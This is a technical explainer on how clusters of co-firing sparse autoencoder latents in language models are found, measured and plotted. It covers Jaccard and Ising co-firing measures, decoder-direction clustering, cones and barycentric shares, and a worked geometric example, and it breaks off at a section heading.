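# Small clusters of co-firing sparse autoencoder latents as interpretable subspaces

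## Sparse autoencoders and the latents that fire together

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. Each part corresponds to a latent, a learned unit that stays at zero on most text and fires on a little of it. Researchers usually interpret latents one at a time, labeling one as the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, and another as Arabic script. But some latents form clusters, of two to a handful, that fire on the same pieces of text more often than they would if they fired independently. The relative strengths of the latents in a cluster appear to carry additional meaning. It is an open question whether the single latent or the small subspace spanned by a cluster is the better unit of analysis.

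### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour because it takes little compute to study, this vector has 768 entries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it a natural place to look for interpretable subspaces.

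The individual entries are hard to interpret, and so are individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model represents, such as the text being in French. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If the model represents many thousands of properties, their directions must overlap, so a measurement along one also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

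All of this assumes that features are directions in the first place. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a direction for furriness: the further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as furry. In the form behind most work on sparse autoencoders, which Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write out, an activation vector x is a constant plus a sum of feature directions w, each with a weight f that is zero or positive:

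x = constant + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the name "linear representation hypothesis" covers a family of claims, some about offsets between vectors, some about what a linear readout can recover, and some about sums like the one above. They also note that a linear feature can have more than one dimension; the days of the week, for instance, seem to need a plane. Sparse autoencoders therefore build in an extra assumption, that every feature has exactly one direction.

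### Encoder, non-linearity, decoder

The autoencoder works in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix E, adds a learned bias c, and passes the result through a non-linearity σ:

a = σ(Ex + c)

This gives one number per latent, its activation strength. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is another learned bias, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, which stays the same for every token and usually has length one. The strength aᵢ changes from token to token and is never negative, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but not subtract it. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary width and far exceeds the number of entries in the vector. Gemma Scope, a public suite of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, has widths from about 16,000 to about a million.

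The non-linearity determines which latents count as active. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that ReLU allows false positives, because the encoder's output for a latent tends to be low when its feature is absent but isn't always negative. For example, if the output is 0.4 when the feature is absent and 2.5 when it is present, ReLU keeps both. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false positive but also reduces the correct value to 2.0. Their alternative, JumpReLU, has a separate threshold for each latent. With a threshold of 0.5, the 0.4 becomes zero and the 2.5 is unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applies another non-linearity, TopK, to language models. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token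 and sets all others to zero.

These engineering details matter when interpreting the relative strengths of two latents. Subtracting 0.5 from strengths of 3 and 1 changes their ratio from 3 to 5. Under TopK, a latent can drop out of a cluster only because unrelated latents on the same token were stronger.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make one quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(a)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on latent activity, weighted by λ. Early autoencoders used the L1 penalty, the sum of all activation strengths. It penalises strong activations as well as numerous ones, so it biases the strengths downward. JumpReLU autoencoders use L0, the number of active latents. TopK autoencoders need no penalty because k fixes that number in advance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that, whatever the method, fewer active latents at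 a given width normally means a larger reconstruction error.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. The rest is error that no latent describes. Better sparsity and reconstruction would not prove much by themselves. We would learn nothing from an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent per token, but Gao and colleagues note that it could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space.

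### Latents, features and labels

Earlier papers used "feature" both for the properties a model represents and for the units an autoencoder learns. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units latents to keep the two apart. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents and has no term for whether a latent matches a property the model represents, so a latent is at best an estimate of a feature.

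The estimate can be wrong when features tend to occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Weaker correlations can also cause errors. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model with five known features, about two of which are present at a time, and an autoencoder with an L0 of 1.8, which is slightly too low. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four included some of its direction, and when the correlation was negative, they included some of the opposite direction. The latents did not mix features when the correlation was zero.

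Training doesn't attach a meaning to a latent, so researchers have to supply one afterwards. They usually collect the texts on which the latent fires most strongly and look for what those texts share. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts for each latent they discuss. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, another language model usually does the labelling. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. The labelling model writes a one-sentence description based on up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the latent's range of activation strengths. A second model then tests whether the description separates active from inactive examples.

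Labels made this way can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evaluations in which autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting or steering towards concepts that researchers had picked in advance. They argue that the real strength of autoencoders is finding concepts nobody had thought to specify. If that is right, accurate labels are especially important, because there is no prior concept to check them against.

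### Why independence matters

Two latents fire independently when the rate at which they fire together equals the product of their separate rates. If two independent latents each fire on one token in a hundred, they should fire together on one in ten thousand.

Suppose every latent in a dictionary fired independently of the others. The tokens on which a given latent fires would then contain the same mixture of other latents as text in general. Those other latents would vary from example to example, so whatever the examples had in common would belong to the latent under study. Its label would apply regardless of what else was active, and one could describe a token by listing the labels of its active latents.

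If the latent instead usually fires with one particular partner, its examples also share the partner's meaning, and a label based on them may describe the pair rather than the latent alone. Looking only at top-activating texts makes this worse, because they rarely include tokens on which the latent fires weakly beside a stronger latent. Sampling from every quarter of the activation range recovers some of these tokens, but still for only one latent at a time.

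Independence is a strict standard, and a latent's label can be accurate without it. A latent for football and a latent for the word "goal" will fire together because people often use the word when writing about football, but both labels may still be exactly right. So a departure from independence is only a reason to check the labels.

There is separate evidence that active latents do not behave like a list of properties. If they did, the latents active on "shovel" would stay on in "yellow shovel", and some for "yellow" would join them. Bolik and colleagues placed each of 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives one by one. Between roughly 20 and 60 percent of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share rose with each added adjective. The pattern held across several kinds of autoencoder and for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The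 test exaggerates the loss somewhat because it treats a latent as either on or off. In the smallest model, most of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer were near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Even so, which latents fire on a word clearly depends on the words around it.

### Observed and expected co-firing

In a study posted to the forum LessWrong in late 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested whether latents fire independently. They used seven autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2b. They compared how often each pair of latents fired on the same token with the product of their separate firing rates, which is the rate expected if the two were independent. For GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as firing only when its activation exceeded 1.5, to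 reduce noise.

The observed counts spread more widely than independence allows. Many pairs coincided much less often than expected, and some coincided more often. This was true both of the ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and of the JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b. (The latter now belong to an older generation: as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) recounts, Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models.)

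In the larger GPT-2 autoencoders, about 30 latents fire on each token, which makes 435 pairs per token, so co-firing is ordinary. With 24,576 latents in the dictionary, a latent of average frequency fires on about one token in 800. Two such latents, if independent, would fire together about three times in two million tokens, which is roughly the sample size Clarke and colleagues used. Chance could explain why such a pair fires together six times or never, but not several hundred times. Even a large excess may only reflect that the topics and phrases the two latents respond to often appear together in ordinary writing. The counts can identify groups that deserve a closer look, but they cannot show that a combination means anything.

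Clusters become smaller and rarer as dictionary width grows in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke takes this to suggest that clusters are a phenomenon of small autoencoders with coarse latents.

An example from Gemma-2-2b shows what a meaningful combination might look like. One latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and both are partly active on phrases such as "most of". Going by the labels, the phrase is a bit of "some" and a bit of "all", but this description explains little. Taken together, the two strengths could mark a point between the two quantities, closer to "all of" the more that latent dominates. Clarke and colleagues grant that this combination is predictable from its parts. It is harder to tell whether the position between the two latents holds information that neither strength gives alone, and whether that position, rather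 than either latent, should be labelled.

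## How a cluster is found and plotted

Researchers have to discover that the "some of" and "all of" latents belong together before they can ask whether the balance between them carries meaning. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so the search has to be automatic. Clarke and colleagues count how often each pair fires together, keep the pairs that do so most consistently, and treat latents connected by those pairs as a cluster. They then plot the tokens that activate the cluster and look for a pattern. Most of these steps involve a choice that can create, split or hide a cluster.

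### Counting pairs

The procedure passes text through the language model and the autoencoder in batches of 4,096 tokens. For GPT-2 Small, the sample is 500 batches, or about two million tokens. For every pair of latents, the procedure counts the tokens on which both exceed the activation threshold (1.5 for GPT-2 Small).

The threshold removes noise, but it also removes weak activations that might matter. If two latents have strengths of 3 and 1.2 on a token and the threshold lies between them, only the first counts as active. A pair that usually fires this unevenly may never form a cluster. Strengths also have no common scale across autoencoders, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 1 for a Gemma-2-2b autoencoder.

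Raw counts favour the few latents that are active on a very large number of tokens, because these coincide with nearly everything. Clarke and colleagues therefore use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does:

Jaccard(i, j) = nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ)

Suppose one latent fires on 500,000 tokens and another fires on 2,000 of those tokens. They fire together 2,000 times, but their similarity is only 0.004. Two latents that each fire on 2,000 tokens and share 1,000 of them fire together half as often but have a similarity of 0.33.

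This correction has side effects. The Jaccard similarity of two latents cannot exceed the rarer one's frequency divided by the more common one's. This limits scores in the many clusters that have a hub, a latent active on most of the cluster's tokens, and several spokes, latents that fire with the hub in particular cases. If the hub fires on 10,000 tokens and a spoke on 1,000, they can score at most 0.1, even if the spoke never fires without the hub. Jaccard similarity also doesn't correct for co-firing by chance. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33, the same as the closely related pair above. If each fires on one token in a hundred, the score expected by chance falls to about 0.005, so this is a problem only for very frequent latents.

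### From pairs to clusters

The similarities define a graph, with a node for each latent and a weighted edge for each pair that fires together. At first, a very large number of weak edges connect most of the graph. Clarke and colleagues delete every edge whose weight is below a cut-off, which they adjust by binary search until no connected group has more than 200 latents. They set aside isolated latents, which have no remaining edges. The remaining connected groups are the clusters.

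Latents can belong to the same connected group without all firing together, as long as a path of edges links them. In GPT-2 Small, seven latents that each fire on one day of the week form a cluster through a shared hub. Without the hub, all seven would be isolated if they never fired on the same token, because their similarity would be zero. Isolated latents are therefore not necessarily independent.

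The largest group determines the cut-off for the entire graph, so one dense region can raise it enough to break up weaker clusters elsewhere. This happened with Gemma-2-2b, where many latents fired together on the special token that starts a sequence. Clarke and colleagues solved the problem by ignoring activations on start, end and padding tokens. This was unnecessary for the GPT-2 autoencoders because their training data did not include the start token. Latents that track a token's position in the text may cause a similar problem, because the latents with the most edges tended to resemble the model's position vectors.

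The cut-off can also exclude a latent that seems to belong in a cluster. The months cluster in GPT-2 Small has no latent for May. The dictionary contains one that appears to represent May, but its links to the other month latents fell below the cut-off.

Other pruning methods discard different information. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores pairs by normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one latent fired helps to predict whether the other did. It keeps the top one percent of pairs, looks for densely linked communities rather than groups that are merely connected, and drops any community with fewer than four latents. This leaves 814 clusters but excludes any two-latent cluster, such as "some of" and "all of".

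### Plotting the tokens

For each cluster, Clarke and colleagues search the training text for tokens that activate its latents. They represent each token by the activation strengths of those latents alone, so a cluster of five latents gives five numbers per token. To plot the tokens in two dimensions, they use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, called a component, is a weighted sum of the original strengths. Plotting the first two components gives the two-dimensional view in which the points are most spread out.

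That view is not always the most informative. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the first component usually measured overall intensity, while the days of the week formed a circle in the second and third. Clarke and colleagues also plot the second and third components for days, but the first and third for number words. Five components give ten possible pairs and seven give 21, so someone looking for a shape has many chances to find one.

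Common words can dominate the components, so Clarke and colleagues repeated the analysis of a cluster of ordinal words on custom prompts with equal numbers of each word from "zeroth" to "tenth".

PCA on strengths also ignores the angles between decoder directions. These are usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For example, two tokens with strengths (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart in PCA on strengths. But if the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vectors they add to the reconstruction are only 0.63 apart. Engels and colleagues avoid this problem by applying PCA to the cluster contribution, the part of the reconstruction that comes from the cluster's latents.

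Both kinds of plot leave out every latent outside the cluster. About 80 latents fire on an average token in the standard 16,000-latent autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Clarke and colleagues report that the latents that fire most strongly on a cluster's tokens are less likely to belong to the cluster in Gemma-2-2b than in GPT-2 Small. A tidy plot may therefore show only a small part of what the model represents on those tokens.

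Finally, someone chooses which plots to show. For Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues generated clusters at four layers and looked through those with five to seven latents for cases they could interpret. Their examples show that interpretable clusters exist, but not how common they are. The project's summaries also differ in emphasis. Clarke (2024) wrote in a talk abstract, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, that only a subset of the jointly mapped subspaces make sense one latent at a time. The LessWrong post describes the latents as largely interpretable on their own, and neither source gives a count.

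### Grouping by decoder direction

Engels and colleagues group latents by how similar their decoder directions are, not by how often they fire together. For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, whose autoencoder has 65,536 latents, they linked each latent to the two with the most similar directions and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. The resulting connected groups formed about 2,700 clusters. When they varied the cut-off, low values merged all the latents into one cluster and high values left each latent in its own cluster. The days-of-the-week cluster appeared only at intermediate values.

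They also inspected their plots by eye, but reported how many they had looked at. They found three clear circles among about 500 GPT-2 clusters, for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, and two among about 2,000 Mistral clusters. They also scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on whether their points formed a shape that does not break down into simpler parts, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

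Two latents could cover a two-dimensional feature, but both would have to be active nearly all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expect the autoencoder to learn many latents within the plane, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. The method depends on there being enough latents to keep neighbours above the cosine similarity cut-off. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle are 51 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.62 between neighbours, so a cut-off of 0.5 leaves them connected in a ring. Five are 72 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.31, so the same cut-off separates them all.

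If only two latents span the plane, their directions may well be close to perpendicular. Strengths cannot be negative, so two nearly parallel directions can reach only a thin wedge of the plane, while two perpendicular ones can reach a quarter of it. When a small group has to cover a whole feature, each latent is most useful if it adds something the others cannot. Such latents belong together even though their cosine similarity is near zero, as one would also expect for two unrelated latents.

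*Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) describes a different kind of dictionary, trained on image embeddings with a set of directions for each labelled concept. Directions for the same concept were often active together but nearly perpendicular. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves more generally that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions does not constrain the similarity of their activations, even when reconstruction is exact.

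Clustering by co-firing can miss latents that have similar directions but rarely fire together. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in Gemma-2-2b that responds to the words "two" to "ten" but not to "one". They trained a linear probe, a single direction that detects number words from "one" to "ten". The latent closest to that direction was the latent for "one", but it rarely fires with the other number latents, so no sensible cut-off would have included it in the cluster. Engels and colleagues suggest scoring each pair of latents by its cosine or Jaccard similarity, whichever is larger.

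Grouping latents by co-firing and by decoder direction gives more similar results for large groups. Li and colleagues counted latents as co-firing if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, and divided a Gemma-2-2b dictionary into a few very large groups, one of which contained latents for code and mathematics. These groups matched those based on decoder direction far more closely than expected by chance. The phi coefficient gave the best match. It is a correlation between two on-off variables and, unlike Jaccard similarity, is zero when latents are independent. However, a match between groups as broad as code and English prose does not guarantee that the two methods would agree on a small cluster, such as five latents for the word "how".

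A third method, k-subspace clustering, also uses decoder directions but does not require them to be similar. It works like k-means, except that each group has a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centre, and each direction joins the subspace it fits best. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to divide 16,384 latents of a Gemma-2-9B autoencoder into 512 groups, and separately into 768. The clustering started from widely spread directions because random starts work less well.

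Perpendicular latents can therefore share a group. However, any two directions lie in some plane and any three in some three-dimensional space, so a good fit is informative only when a group has more latents than dimensions. The algorithm would have no basis for grouping two latents just because they span a plane. The directions also don't show whether the latents ever fire on the same token.

### Ising couplings

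Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use co-firing but try to separate direct links from indirect ones. Suppose latents A and B both tend to fire when C does and have no other connection. A and B will often fire together, so a pairwise count will link them. An Ising model can attribute their co-firing to C.

The model ignores activation strengths. It sets sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability:

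p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Each latent has a number h, its field, which accounts for how often it fires in general. Each pair of latents has a number J, its coupling. A positive coupling makes the two latents more likely to be both on or both off, and a negative one makes it more likely that only one is on. For each pattern of on and off latents, the model adds up these contributions, and the pattern's probability grows exponentially with the total.

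If every other latent stays fixed, a coupling of 0.5 makes a latent's odds of firing about 7.4 times as high when its partner is active. A coupling of zero means the partner makes no difference. Very frequent latents get a high field but mostly weak couplings, so they do not need a separate correction like Jaccard's.

Calculating exact probabilities would mean summing over every possible pattern, which is impossible for thousands of latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit the model by using the states of the other latents to predict whether each one is active, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. They then look for communities of latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. The sign of a coupling gives a clue to how the autoencoder has divided the feature. Finally, they test whether a few principal components account for most of the variation in each community.

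### Five measures compared

Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of three features (colours, days and temperature), they used labelled examples to pick the top three latents. The nine latents form 36 pairs, nine within a feature and 27 between features. A good measure should give high scores to the pairs within a feature and low scores to the rest.

| Measure | What it compares | Separation of the three groups |
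|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | Angle between decoder directions | Failed |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one latent fires when the other does | Among the clearest |
| Pearson correlation | Whether strengths rise and fall together | Failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | Co-firing relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | Dependence with all other latents held fixed | Among the clearest |

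The result favours co-firing over direction, but nine latents are a small sample. The test may also have disadvantaged decoder similarity. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues select latents one at a time, choosing each time the direction that best explains what the previous choices left unexplained. This favours directions at wide angles to each other. If they picked the nine latents in the same way, as seems likely, the low cosine similarities within each group are partly due to the selection method.

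Jaccard similarity was not among the five measures. The most similar of them is conditional co-activation, which divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which one of them fires, rather than by the number on which either fires. For the hub and spoke described earlier, the probability that the hub fires when the spoke does is 1, while their Jaccard similarity is 0.1. Conditional co-activation takes much less computation than Ising couplings, and it did about as well on these nine latents.

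Separating nine known latents is easier than finding groups in a full dictionary. On an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still consider grouping latents after training an unreliable workaround, because a latent that responds to several things can blur the boundaries between groups.

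## How activation strengths give a position in a cluster's span

The methods above group latents into clusters. On each token, the activation strengths of a cluster's latents give a point in the low-dimensional space those latents span. If the balance between "some of" and "all of" carries meaning, that meaning is in the point's position. Computing the positions is simple, but it is easy to plot them misleadingly.

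### The cluster contribution and its cone

For a cluster of n latents, the cluster contribution on a token is the sum of each strength times its decoder direction:

v = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Multiplying each latent's decoder direction by its activation strength and adding the results gives a position in the cluster's span. This is the decoder's formula without the bias and with every latent outside the cluster set to zero. The span is the set of all points these sums could reach if the strengths could take any value, positive or negative. Two non-parallel directions span a plane, and three that do not lie in one plane span a three-dimensional space.

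Activation strengths are never negative, as *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. The cluster's contribution therefore reaches only part of the span, a region that Bhalla and colleagues describe as a cone. The cone's tip is at zero, where none of the cluster's latents is active, and its edges run along the decoder directions.

With two latents, the cone is a flat wedge. If their directions are 60 degrees apart, it covers a sixth of the plane. With three latents, the cone covers an eighth of their span if the directions are at right angles to each other, and about 4 percent if they are 60 degrees apart.

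The cone also explains how rings appear in plots. In the weekday circle of Engels and colleagues, the first component measures intensity, which sets the radius, so they suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone. Seen from the tip, the cone looks like a ring or a disc, with the most strongly activating tokens furthest from the centre.

### Total strength and shares

A list of strengths contains two kinds of information, which are easier to interpret separately. One is the total, S = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. The other is the set of shares, each strength divided by that total: sᵢ = aᵢ/S. The contribution is then

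v = S(s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ)

Strengths of (2, 1, 1) and (6, 3, 3) both give shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent. Their contributions lie on the same ray from the tip of the cone, with the second three times as far from the tip as the first.

Shares are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as barycentric coordinates, which are weights that place a point between fixed corners. Here the corners are the tips of the decoder directions. Two latents give a line segment, three a triangle, and four a tetrahedron, and each of these shapes is called a simplex. A token with all its strength in one latent sits at that latent's corner. In a triangle, shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent put a token halfway between the first corner and the midpoint of the opposite side.

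Shares are only meaningful when the total strength is well above the noise. Strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 give the same shares as 4 and 2, but a small error changes the shares much more when the strengths are 0.2 and 0.1.

Averaging strengths over tokens can also mislead, because it hides differences between tokens. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compare ordinal words in Gemma-2-2b by plotting each latent's mean strength for each word, scaled so that the means sum to one. If half the tokens for a word had strengths (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4), the means would be (2, 2), the same as if every token had strengths (2, 2). Telling these cases apart requires computing the shares for each token separately.

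### A worked example

Suppose a cluster has two latents with unit-length decoder directions 60 degrees apart. On each of five tokens, the two latents' activation strengths sum to 4, but in different proportions.

| Strengths | Share of second latent | Angle from first direction | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0% | 0° | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 25% | 13.9° | 3.61 |
| (2, 2) | 50% | 30° | 3.46 |
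| (1, 3) | 75% | 46.1° | 3.61 |
| (0, 4) | 100% | 60° | 4 |

The lengths and angles follow from the inner products between the decoder directions. The inner product of two vectors of length one is their cosine similarity, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees. Arranged in a matrix G, the inner products are 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The squared length of a contribution is

‖v‖² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢGᵢⱼaⱼ = a₁² + a₂² + 2 × 0.5 × a₁a₂

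For strengths of (3, 1), the squared length is 9 + 1 + 3 = 13, so the length is 3.61. The inner product of the contribution with the first direction is 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Dividing this by the length gives a cosine of 0.971, so the angle between them is 13.9 degrees.

The same formula gives the distance between two tokens when applied to the difference between their strengths. For the two endpoints, the difference is (4, −4) and the squared distance is 16 + 16 − 16 = 16, so they are 4 apart in the model's space. A plot of raw strengths ignores the angle between the directions, which removes the last term and puts the endpoints √32, or about 5.66, apart.

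All five points have the same total, so they lie on a straight line, one unit apart. The middle of the line is closer to the tip of the cone than the ends are, so an even blend's contribution is about 13 percent shorter than a pure token's with the same total. A plot of "intensity" therefore depends on whether intensity means total or length.

Plotting raw strengths distorts the relative distances between tokens. When two latents' directions are 60 degrees apart, the tokens (2, 2) and (4, 4), which have the same shares but different totals, are 3.46 apart in the model's space and 2.83 apart on the raw axes. The raw plot understates differences in total and exaggerates differences in balance, inflating the variance in balance by a factor of three relative to the variance in total. Because principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, this can change which component comes first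 and make a continuum between two latents look more prominent than it is in the model. The raw plot matches the model's geometry only when the directions are perpendicular.

### How thresholds and penalties change a blend

An on/off analysis discards the shares. With the threshold of 1.5 that Clarke and colleagues use for GPT-2 Small, (4, 0) and (3, 1) become the same firing pattern, with the first latent on and the second off. The five tokens reduce to three patterns, and only the even blend, (2, 2), counts as co-firing. The Ising model of Bhalla and colleagues treats any strength above zero as active, which also leaves three patterns, but here (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) become identical. Either rule may be good enough to find a cluster, but neither can show whether the balance within it matters.

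The activation strengths may themselves be biased. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) derives the optimal strengths under an L1 penalty when the decoder directions are perpendicular. Its objective uses half the squared error, so the penalty subtracts its full weight λ from every active latent. For two directions at 60 degrees, the same calculation subtracts two thirds of λ from each. Subtracting the same amount from both latents shifts an uneven blend towards the stronger one. At 60 degrees with λ = 0.5, for example, strengths of (3, 1) become (2.67, 0.67), and the second latent's share falls from 25 to 20 percent.

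JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage but leaves gaps in the cone. If both latents have a threshold of 0.5, each latent's share of a blend with a total activation of 4 must be at least 12.5 percent. A token with a total below 1 can't be a blend at all, so weakly activating tokens will look pure whatever the model represents on them.

### When the strengths are not unique

Two different sets of strengths can give the same contribution only when the decoder directions are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two directions at 60 degrees are independent, so each point in their wedge corresponds to exactly one pair of strengths.

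If two latents have unit-length directions 60 degrees apart, and a third has a unit-length direction halfway between them, the first two directions sum to a vector of length 1.73 that points the same way as the third. Activation strengths of (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3.46) and (1, 1, 1.73) therefore all give the same position in the plane. The first looks like an even blend of two latents, the second like the third latent alone, and the last like a mixture of all three. Each latent's share depends on how the encoder divides the activation among them, even when the position is fixed.

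In an extreme case, three latents lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Their non-negative strengths can combine to reach every point in the plane, which is impossible with only two latents. But equal strengths cancel out, so the cluster may contribute nothing on a token where all three latents are active.

If a cluster has more latents than its span has dimensions, its decoder directions are linearly dependent, so different sets of strengths can give the same position. Dalili and Mahdavi report this kind of redundancy within clusters of decoder directions. Nearly dependent directions cause a milder version of the problem. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, moving one unit of strength from one latent to the other shifts the cluster's contribution by only 0.32, compared with 1 if the directions are 60 degrees apart. A small change in the activation vector can then greatly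 change each latent's share.

Linear independence within a cluster does not determine how an activation vector divides between clusters. One autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 latents in a 768-dimensional space, so the full dictionary must be linearly dependent. Bhalla and colleagues give a condition under which an idealised encoder would still find the right latents. For a feature contained in the span of k latents, the condition requires that the reconstruction error be small and that any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a plane, the limit is one third. A dictionary containing the 60-degree pair fails this condition, so the guarantee does not apply, although the encoder might still succeed.

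### Four ways to plot a cluster

Once a cluster has been chosen, there are four obvious things to plot.

| Plot | What each point shows | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | The model's full activation vector | Every other feature active on the token |
| Projection onto the span | The point in the span nearest to the activation vector | Parts of other features that point into the span |
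| Cluster contribution | Strengths times decoder directions | Anything the encoder removed or assigned to other latents |
| Raw strengths | One strength per axis | The same omissions, plus the missing angles between directions |

The projection uses the cluster's decoder directions but not its activation strengths. Its coordinates are the inner products of the activation vector with each decoder direction, multiplied by the inverse of G to correct for the overlap between directions. In the 60-degree example, inner products of 3.5 and 2.5 give coordinates of (3, 1). Inner products of 4 and 1 give (4.67, −1.33). The negative coordinate puts this point outside the cone, so no combination of strengths could reach it.

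Bhalla and colleagues compared all four plots for days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, using three latents for each feature. They treated the original activations as the ground truth and found that projection onto the span reproduced their continuous shape most faithfully, probably because it bypasses the encoder's non-linearity. For example, if the encoder's estimate for the second latent is 0.3 and its threshold is 0.5, the encoder sets that latent to zero, and the cluster contribution moves the token to the edge of the cone. The projection keeps the small component and so preserves smooth curves.

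This comparison may not generalise far, because it is visual, with no score attached, and covers only two features. The method of choosing latents may also have favoured the projection. If Bhalla and colleagues again chose directions by the variance they explain, the resulting span will preserve the shape of the activations. The prompts also followed fixed templates, such as a time followed by a day, so little else varied between them. More varies in ordinary text, where unrelated latents can shift the projection. For example, an unrelated latent with a strength of 10, whose direction has a component of 0.1 along the second decoder direction, would move a token's projection from (4, 0) to (4, 1) without changing the cluster contribution.

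Engels and colleagues provide some separate support for projection. They found the weekday plane in Mistral 7B by plotting cluster contributions, then projected the model's own activations on weekday prompts onto that plane. The weekdays again formed a circle, so the encoder alone did not create the shape.

The projection seems the better choice for finding what the model represents across a whole feature. The cluster contribution is more direct for studying what the autoencoder's latents do together, because it contains nothing from outside the cluster. Raw strengths are useful for seeing which latent is responsible for a pattern, but distances and angles on a plot of them are unreliable.

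### Why a star or a triangle proves little

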